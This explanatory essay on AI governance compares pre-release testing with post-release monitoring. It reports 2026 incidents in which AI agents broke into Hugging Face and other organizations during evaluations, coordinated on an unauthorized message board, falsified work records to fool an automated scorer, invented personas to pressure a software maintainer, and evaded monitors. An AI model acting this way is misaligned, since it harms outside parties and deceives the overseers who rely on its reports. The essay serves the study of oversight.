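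The writer Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, dispute this distinction in their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI as Normal Technology* treats nuclear war as a non-speculative risk, but forecasters disagree widely about that as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Alexander and his colleagues also recall that in early 2020 some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

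They are right that an unreliable probability is no reason to assume that a risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to address the risk, with research to reduce the uncertainty and defenses that would help whether or not the risk is real. They are much less willing to accept restrictions on freedom justified only by beliefs that reasonable people reject. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about restrictions such as requiring a license to build a powerful model.

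### Preparing before harm occurs

A hospital can restore its records after an attack only if it made backups beforehand. Resilience therefore requires action before the harm, but it doesn't require predicting exactly what the harm will be. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to make shocks less likely to cause any damage. A shock could be the sudden release of a powerful open-weight model or the theft of a company's weights.

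They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, for example a free press;
- building the knowledge and institutions that other defenses depend on, for example by hiring more technical experts in government;
- defenses that help however AI develops, for example paying or otherwise encouraging software makers to find their own flaws with AI;
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, for example releasing open models to promote competition.

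Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with very different views of AI to accept the first three groups. That seems realistic, since the AI Futures Project also supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Alexander and his colleagues describe the two as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

They disagree about the last group. *AI as Normal Technology* favors spreading AI widely, partly because a flaw in one dominant model would affect everyone who relies on it. Alexander and his colleagues doubt that wide adoption makes a society better at responding to a shock. They ask whether a government could cut off money to terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

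Both sides have a point because they describe different kinds of shock. Having many alternatives limits the damage if a dominant model fails, but if criminals start using a dangerous ability, a government can restrict it faster when only a few companies provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the last group "cautiously" and being ready to change course. Changing course is harder with an open-weight model because nobody can recall it.

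### Finding out what happens in use

People have to know what is going wrong before they can adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that remarkably little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. Existing collections of incidents depend on news reports, which cover some kinds of failure better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call for "evidence-seeking policies", government measures meant to produce better information.

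The best known is adverse event reporting. Doctors and drug companies already report suspected side effects of medicines, and under a similar rule a hospital might report each time an AI tool misled its staff about a diagnosis. A US government advisory committee recommended a system of this kind for AI in 2023. The essay or its notes mention other policies:

- transparency reports, in which an AI company might publish how many accounts it closed for fraud;
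- whistleblower protection, so that an engineer could tell a regulator about a hidden failure without being fired;
- legal protection for outside researchers, so that a company could not sue someone for testing its chatbot in good faith.

Companies that host models could provide some of the most useful data. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify a criminal afterward than to judge each request as it arrives, because investigators may have hundreds of requests from one account and a real attack to compare them with. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted might also deter some people. But in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. They proposed minimum standards for monitoring and reporting misuse for anyone who hosts a model, open or closed.

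This affects the debate over open models. Outside researchers can study them more freely, but no single company can watch how people use them. The paper says policymakers should consider how much evidence any AI policy would produce, along with its benefits and risks.

In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan matches each stage of AI's spread to a kind of measurement. Standard tests, or benchmarks, measure a model's abilities. Uplift studies measure whether people do a job better with a product built on the model, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure how society has adapted. Measurements of risk should be separated in a similar way, for the reasons shown in the fraud example.

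### How fast people adopt AI

Watching for harm and adapting to it takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough time, because they think adopting AI takes decades where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, for example to estimate someone's risk of committing a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

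Generative AI, which produces text and images, seems to have spread faster. A survey found that 40% of US adults used it in August 2024. But most used it rarely, and it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine the speed of adoption, and that many of them don't wait for their employer's approval. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Hours of use may also understate AI's influence, since an official could take a trade policy from a chatbot in a single session. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the most important users, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

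These figures mostly measure different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI in one sense, but still makes the decision. Still, the doctors' figure weakens the claim that safety concerns keep new AI out of high-stakes work, because doctors could start using a new system without their hospital's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very fast adoption could leave regulators unable to act in time, and they call the rate of adoption a key metric to track.

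Slow adoption protects society mainly against accidents. It does less to prevent misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to redesign a factory or persuade a regulator before using a model. The case against relying on pre-release gates to stop misuse therefore depends much more on how good the other defenses are.

### Whether failures come early and stay small

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most dangerous faults to appear while little is at stake. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and nobody would give such a system control of anything important. In a real case, the self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its competitor Waymo and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the business.

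Some harms are harder to notice. The paper acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much damage social media has done, and that regulators have been slow to act. It predicts that some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media. Where AI causes gradual or widely spread harm, people might not recognize the first failures, so they would have to start collecting data before anyone is sure what the problem is.

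Deception is a more serious difficulty, because a system could behave well during testing and cause harm only after people give it more power. Researchers have already observed some deceptive behavior in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless call deception "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and many defenses outside the model would still work if detection failed.

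*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people already give AI a role in consequential decisions, including in the US military, and that more capable models tend to be harder to interpret. The concern about detection has some support, since Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to hide sabotage. That result doesn't show whether Astra would choose to hide sabotage without being told to.

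The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. The CIA has good computer security but still has to worry that some employees are Russian spies. Alexander and his colleagues think outside controls are useful while AI is near human ability, mainly because they give people time to make sure that more capable systems don't want to cause harm.

If deception is an engineering problem, developers have to do part of that work before release. Harm monitoring can detect little in a system that has not yet misbehaved. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that developers should address deception both during development and throughout deployment, and that doing so is already a standard part of safety evaluations.

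### Whether the same defenses stop every attacker

A filter that blocks malicious links works whether a person or an AI sent them, but AI can increase the number of attacks. If criminals send a million phishing emails and a filter stops 99% of them, 10,000 get through. If AI lets them send ten million, 100,000 get through, and the filter has to stop 99.9% to bring that back down to 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defenders will have to strengthen their systems, and they expect AI to help. For example, Google used language models to improve its automated search for flaws in open-source software, so that programmers could fix them before attackers found them.

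Advocates of resilience prefer to measure the offense-defense balance, which is whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more, instead of measuring offensive abilities alone. They think AI often helps defenders more in cybersecurity because defenders can examine their own systems first. If developers trained models to be useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

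O'Keefe argued in another 2024 post on his blog, *Jural Networks*, that giving many people access to a technology that favors defense can still increase risk. This could happen, for example, if some defenders are slow to fix flaws. A large bank may fix a flaw within a day of learning about it, while a small hospital takes six months. Even if the technology helps defenders more on average, attackers can target the hospital while the flaw remains.

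The AI Futures Project raises a more basic objection, that ordinary security measures would fail against an AI far more capable than people, much as a good password fails to stop a determined national intelligence agency. It also fears that the defending AI systems might be misaligned and could then cooperate with the attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can limit its power. For example, a company can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs and install automatic cutoffs that stop it when something goes wrong. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who use AI as a tool, except in relatively few tasks, such as chess.

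They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can check both predictions, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both are already turning out to be wrong. It cites a projection from the Forecasting Research Institute that models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than humans in debates when it had information about its opponents.

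The forecasting evidence suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may turn out to be wrong, although an AI that matched the best forecasters would not yet have beaten them. The debate study is weaker evidence because the prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and a person who changes their mind about a debate topic usually gives up nothing.

### What the authors want from testing

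Narayanan and Kapoor list audits before deployment among the useful ways to control AI, because an audit can reveal a catastrophic failure before it happens. But they don't think a test result should be the main evidence that a model is safe, or that safeguards inside the model should be the main defense.

The 2024 essay proposed a different purpose for red teaming, the practice of having testers play the part of attackers. Someone can always find a way to misuse a useful model, so there is little point in testing whether misuse is possible. Testers should instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to stop them. If a model could carry out a whole phishing attack, from searching profiles to hiding the evidence, email providers would need to know. OpenAI used tests in roughly this way when it told software makers about the flaws that Astra had found.

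They also wanted outsiders to lead this work. A developer that builds the most powerful attack it can from its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix, so it has an incentive not to look. OpenAI's tests of Astra are evidence against a strong form of this claim, since the company built demanding attacks and published many of the results. But OpenAI hosts Astra and could restrict the dangerous abilities to vetted users. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights cannot do this, so it has more reason not to look.

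Outside testers can have interests of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence that language models increase biological risk had come from groups funded by a small number of effective altruism organizations. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has long been concerned about AI catastrophes.

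## The objection that danger begins before release

The companies' gates mostly apply when a developer wants to release a model, and harm monitoring usually starts once people outside the company are using it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that a model can endanger the public before either begins. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticizes safety policies for concentrating on tests before release, and cites METR's own earlier work as an example.

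### Consumer products and pathogens

Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, and toy makers check for parts that could choke a child. Testing before sale is early enough because the main danger is to the customer, who does not have the product yet. METR accepts that the same approach suits AI if most of the danger comes from malicious users or from very wide adoption.

An accident at a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens could harm people who have never bought anything from it. Society therefore requires strong security from such laboratories, and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone uses the results. METR wants the same for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It describes three ways such a model could cause harm before release.

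Someone could steal the model's weights, or the technical secrets needed to train a similar model. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop its own staff by shutting off their access. But the weights are still on its computers, where a thief could steal them. METR therefore considers training a model much harder to reverse than using or releasing it.

Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that the public probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system.

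Finally, the model could act in ways nobody intended. This concern is mostly about agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An agent might sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR thinks some of this could happen even during training.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to its staff in February, tests it in April and releases it in May. A bad result in April can stop the release, but it can't undo a theft in January or an employee's misuse of the model in March.

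The same test would have been more useful in January. It could have told the company how well to guard the weights, much as OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights after seeing its test results. METR's objection is therefore to the timing of the tests, and to treating an unreleased model as safe. It recommends that developers:

- test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use;
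- forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle;
- secure the weights and monitor internal use throughout development;
- disclose dangerous abilities and their plans for managing them, even for unreleased models, and protect whistleblowers better.

METR supports the last recommendation with the example of image generators. Without safeguards, a generator can produce a realistic photograph of almost any scene. People who know this can be suspicious of a shocking picture, but if only a few insiders know, anyone with access to an unrestricted version can fool everyone else. METR concedes that secrecy sometimes improves security, and it does not ask companies to announce every ability immediately.

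METR called tests before release probably necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. But it thought these tests were insufficient on their own and that the other measures were much more neglected.

### Reviewing a model before employees use it

When METR published this argument, it could describe the danger from a model's own behavior only as a possibility. By the spring of 2026, there was evidence of it from inside the companies.

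Anthropic had tried something close to METR's first recommendation. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe how the company handled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders. Before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its behavior. But the most worrying behavior emerged only later, while the company monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to test long tasks involving computer networks in so little time.

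Early versions of the model had posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes and had stopped other evaluation jobs when told to stop one. Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions and that the final version was greatly improved. This suggests that monitoring internal use can make a release safer, because the company can find problems while it can still change the model. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before release are still necessary, but that companies should rely mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents well and renewing permission to use them.

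According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 also documented 44 incidents, collected from several companies, in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or trying to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The incidents show that the problem was not confined to one developer, but how common it is can't be determined without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

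### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board could not solve their assigned tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

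A gate at release could not have stopped this incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff used, and the company's technical report on the incident says OpenAI did not intend to release that model. The attack also happened during one of the capability evaluations that a gate depends on. OpenAI's stricter rule for Critical models did not help either, because the company did not give its first warning about that level until August.

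Customer monitoring would also have missed the attack, because no customer was involved. But the same kind of monitoring might have worked inside the company. OpenAI's technical report says the checks OpenAI runs on its released products would have identified the behavior as unsafe. Nobody can confirm this now, but if true, OpenAI already had a way to detect the problem and had not applied it to this research.

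Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed a break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. Victims can report an attack even if no one has released the model responsible, so incident reports can cover internal use, which customer monitoring cannot. Finding the cause is harder. OpenAI had to compare Hugging Face's break-in with its own records to connect the two.

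Some of the warning signs came from training. OpenAI found that agents had started leaving each other notes during training runs in May. METR's minimum is to test a model before widespread internal use, which might have been too late to catch this. That makes METR's recommendation to monitor all of development more important.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on July 21. Anthropic then looked for similar behavior in its own records. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. The earliest break-ins dated from April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

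The breaches happened during testing, so a rule about release could not have prevented them. Victims' reports would also have been a poor way to find them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the breaches because it had kept its test records and eventually searched them.

They were also very rare. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. If each breach came from a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 2% chance of including a breach. The true odds depended on how each test was set up, but the calculation shows why a short check before internal use can miss behavior that appears once thousands of agents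 are at work.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside the task, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates apply only to this test, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The instructions in some runs also wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved as intended. AISI does not know whether the agents always understood that they were dealing with real people.

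In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

A gate on public release would not have covered these runs, because the developers do not sell the models in the configurations that AISI tested. Nor would monitoring ordinary customers. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behavior on July 28, about three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor such tests as they run.

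Still, the test did part of what supporters of testing want by revealing a dangerous tendency that a developer could try to correct before releasing a more capable model. The incident also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defenses outside the model, because an attentive maintainer stopped the malicious code without knowing about AISI's test.

All three incidents concern the last danger METR considered, models behaving in ways nobody intended. They provide no evidence about employees deliberately misusing a model. Nobody stole a model's weights either, although Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders used that model while Anthropic was restricting access to it. The events of 2026 therefore confirm METR's general claim that harm can come before release, but they don't show how likely theft and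 insider misuse are.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents with an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's third mistake was to underplay how unevenly AI improves, since a model can advance quickly in one field while remaining poor in another. They said this mistake led them to underestimate how fast cybersecurity abilities could grow.

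These concessions affect their policy advice. Their 2025 essay argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that it will remain possible as agents improve only if companies and governments invest enough. They use "control" to mean restrictions outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can reach, whereas alignment changes the model itself. They think additional money would do more good if spent on control, partly because known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

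They want more research on controlling agents, practical tools based on that research, and changes in how companies are run so that people use the tools. They also want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. Liability would apply whether an agent did the damage during a test or while working for a customer, which avoids having to choose a dividing line, although someone would still have to trace the harm back to the company.

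Much of this is compatible with METR's recommendations, which also include having developers monitor and restrict agents before release. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that an agent acting without permission is bound to lead to catastrophe. They prefer to build defenses against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they still rely on those defenses to stop malicious users.

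### Whether the behavior became visible while the harm was small

Narayanan and Kapoor say the incidents support their expectation that dangerous faults appear while little is at stake, which they call the "continuity hypothesis". The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and their behavior quickly became widely known. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether the companies will change as a result, which they describe as a test of how useful their framework is.

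The evidence on damage mostly supports them. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, although its agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code. AISI found no real-world harm. Some of the agents were also clumsy. At AISI, one agent set off the alarm by using an anonymity service.

Their claim about visibility is weaker. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents were active for two months before anyone realized what they were doing. This slightly overstates the delay, because OpenAI's technical report says an internal team had seen some of the activity by late May. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its importance, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The public learned of Anthropic's breaches more than three months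 after the first one, and only because another company's disclosure had prompted a search.

The agents also had some success at concealment. They had wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the agents were poor at hiding, but it shows an ability that could improve. The agents that people caught were also probably worse at hiding than average, because an agent that hid its actions perfectly would not appear in any of these reports.

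The investigators had more than a thousand long records, too many for three people to read in the time available, so they searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which focused on about a week of activity. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that, when they edited the report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by their conclusions.

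Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more worrying conclusion from the same events. Giving her personal views on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning that might be the last. According to Mother Jones, she thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. That figure is an impression, and other people could reasonably give a much lower one.

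But her argument does not depend on the number. She expects AI's abilities to advance extremely fast over the following six months, and early failures are useful only if people have time to act on them before a larger one. A gap of two years would give companies time to improve their defenses and governments time to pass laws. A gap of three months might be too short for anyone to respond, even if small failures still came before large ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The July incidents show that a small failure came first, but not how long the gap will be.

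Critics also disagree about the public reaction. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack meant. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote roughly seven weeks later, after OpenAI had slowed some of its research and Anthropic, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), had temporarily halted training and strengthened its security. These are real changes, but the companies made them voluntarily and can reverse them.

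The incidents therefore support a narrower version of the continuity hypothesis. Dangerous behavior appeared before it caused great damage, but people learned about it largely because a victim reported a break-in, AISI had good general security, and the companies decided to publish what they found. Reporting such incidents was still voluntary in the United States. METR now wants developers to log agents' misbehavior systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. Both measures would extend harm monitoring to models that no customer has used.

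### Models that learn after release

The release date could also become less meaningful if models keep learning after it. Today, developers usually fix a language model's weights before testing and releasing it, and conversations with users do not change the weights. A chatbot may remember a user's name, but it does so by looking the name up in stored text. When developers train an updated version, they can test the model again.

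The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. This is called continual learning, and it would change the models' weights. Companies have good reasons to want it. For example, a coding assistant could learn about new software and stop repeating mistakes its users had corrected. But after six months, the model in use would no longer be the one the testers had examined.

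The Oxford essay gives examples of how such an assistant might change without anyone attacking it. Security researchers doing legitimate work could teach it more about exploiting software flaws. It could also become less likely to refuse. Many users who object to a refusal and explain that they are professionals are telling the truth, so a model that learns from users' satisfaction may gradually learn to give in. And because learning changes the same weights that hold its safety training, it could lose some of that training.

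Suppose testers find that a model complies with one dangerous request in 100, and learning from users then raises that rate by a fifth every month. After six months, the model complies with about three in 100. The original test was accurate, but anyone still relying on it would underestimate the rate by a factor of about three.

Testing the model repeatedly is an obvious remedy, but if the model also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. The essay suggests limiting how far a model can change from the tested version before it must be evaluated again. Developers could also keep the parts responsible for safe behavior separate from the parts that learn, or regulators could monitor the model continuously. Another possibility is to check whether the internal mechanisms that make the model refuse still work. None of these methods is ready, and current techniques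 for examining a model's internals assume that it is not changing.

According to the essay, continual learning has not arrived at scale for the most capable models and may be fairly far off, so it does not invalidate today's tests. If it does arrive, testing at release would assess only the model's starting point, and regulators would need data from use to know what the model had become. That data would also be harder to interpret. After an incident, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the original training or something the model learned later, which would be very difficult unless the developer had kept a record of the updates.

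## The case for duties both before and after release

A rule that applies only on the release date misses what happens earlier and can't account for how people use the model later. Some researchers and officials therefore want duties both before and after release. They argue that each stage provides information the other lacks, since tests can reveal an ability while the developer can still hold the model back, and data from use can show how much harm people do with it.

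Drug regulators already check for harm both before and after release. A side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 patients, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' individual observations to data on the whole population, and can then require a new warning or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites this system as a precedent for AI.

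### Three kinds of data from use

Stein and colleagues argue that tests before release can't fully predict a model's effects, partly because people connect models to other tools, which can extend the models' abilities in unexpected ways. They don't want to abolish these tests, however. They sort the information that becomes available after release into three kinds. The last column of the table adds a way testers could use each kind before the next release.

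| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually has it | Use before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model use | Number of users; volume of requests by industry and region | The company that hosts the model | Choosing which settings to test the model in |
| Application use | What people ask an application to do; which tools it can operate; chat logs from users who consent | The company that built the application | Making test tasks resemble real ones |
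| Incidents and impacts | Refused requests and closed accounts; failures and near misses; effects on jobs | Companies, victims, government agencies and researchers | Adjusting thresholds and safeguards |

One company may hold all of this data or very little of it. OpenAI develops its models, hosts them and runs ChatGPT, so it can follow a request from start to finish. But the French company Mistral developed its model Mistral Large, Microsoft hosted it, and other companies could build applications on it. In such cases the host receives the usage data, and its customers expect it to keep that data confidential. With an open-weight model, the data may be scattered among many small hosts.

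Each kind of data is hard to interpret alone. Suppose hospitals report ten cases in which an AI assistant misread a scan. Ten errors would be alarming in 1,000 scans, but in ten million they might be fewer than human doctors would make. The host's usage data provides the total number of scans, and the application's logs might show that the errors began when the hospitals connected the assistant to a new imaging program. Stein and colleagues call monitoring "interconnected" when it links these kinds of data to each other and the findings to a particular remedy.

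Acting on incident data seems to matter as much as collecting it. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that incident reporting in healthcare worked best when standard corrective actions followed. They also note that accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. One plausible reason is that poorer countries may be unable to afford the changes investigators recommend.

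### How a finding after release should change a threshold

The fraud example shows how the feedback could work. Criminals make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs $10 million. Suppose a regulator will accept losses of up to $200 million a year. Losses reach that limit when 10% of attempts succeed, so the regulator sets the threshold for stronger safeguards at that rate. A new model succeeds in 8% of test attempts, and its developer releases it with ordinary safeguards.

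A year later, application logs and police reports show that criminals now make 300 attempts a year, because several popular programs include the model. The test was accurate, but annual losses are 300 × 0.08 × $10 million = $240 million. For the next model, the threshold should therefore be lower:

$200 million ÷ (300 × $10 million) = 6.7%.

If banks then learn to recover half of each loss, the same calculation gives 13.3%, and the regulator can relax the threshold. Feedback can justify looser gates as well as stricter ones, so people who think the gates are too strict also have a reason to want feedback.

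This calculation is possible only because the regulator stated how much damage it would accept. The companies' frameworks don't give such a figure, so if criminals began attacking twice as often, nobody could tell from OpenAI's definition of "Critical" how much it should change.

Test results should also guide monitoring after release. If testers find that a model is unusually good at attacking browsers, its host can watch for requests that look like preparation for such an attack, and browser makers can look for signs of one. Without the test, they would have to monitor everything equally.

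Stein and colleagues warn that a company that has to report misuse may try to detect less of it. Lowering the threshold after each report would make this worse, because the developer that found the most misuse would face the strictest requirements for releasing its next model. Regulators could reduce the problem by relying on data that developers don't control, such as losses reported by banks. Outside monitors could help too, but Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right.

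The method also needs events to count, so it could work for fraud but not for engineered pandemics. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends different measures for different types of harm. It puts prompt response and containment first for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up slowly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting the system down.

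Choosing between testing and monitoring according to the type of harm is more useful than a general demand for both. A government with a limited budget could spend most of its money for biological risks on testing before release and most of its money for fraud on monitoring after release. Each side of the debate would then get the approach it prefers for the harms that best fit its examples.

### What governments require

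Existing rules apply both before and after release, but unevenly. The table shows the main rules in the United States and the European Union as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Measured before release | Measured after release | Who sees the results | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | No harm data; a clearinghouse gathers reports of software flaws | Federal agencies, which share assessments "as appropriate" | No |
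| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National security risks | Further access to some released models | The agency and the developer | No; companies choose to sign |
| EU AI Act and its general-purpose code | Abilities and large-scale risks of the most capable models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | The act does; signing the code is optional |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | Critical safety incidents | The public sees summaries; a state office receives incident reports | Yes |
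| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Risks covered by the developer's safety framework | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | State authorities | Yes, once in force |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Models' alignment during training | Models' alignment in use | The company's auditors and board | No |

In the United States, the government's tests are voluntary. State laws that bind companies leave testing to the companies and require them to report only a few kinds of incident. The European rules come closest to imposing binding duties both before and after release.

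### Federal tests that a company can decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
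2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

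The text places this review before the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The earlier timing partly answers METR's objection that tests come too late, but the developer's own staff may already have used the model for months by then.

The order provides for measuring a model's capabilities but does not make release depend on the results. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models, so a company could get an alarming result and release the model anyway. The order does make some preparation for harm by telling the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds,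 and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details, even though the order classifies the tests but not the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on September 10.

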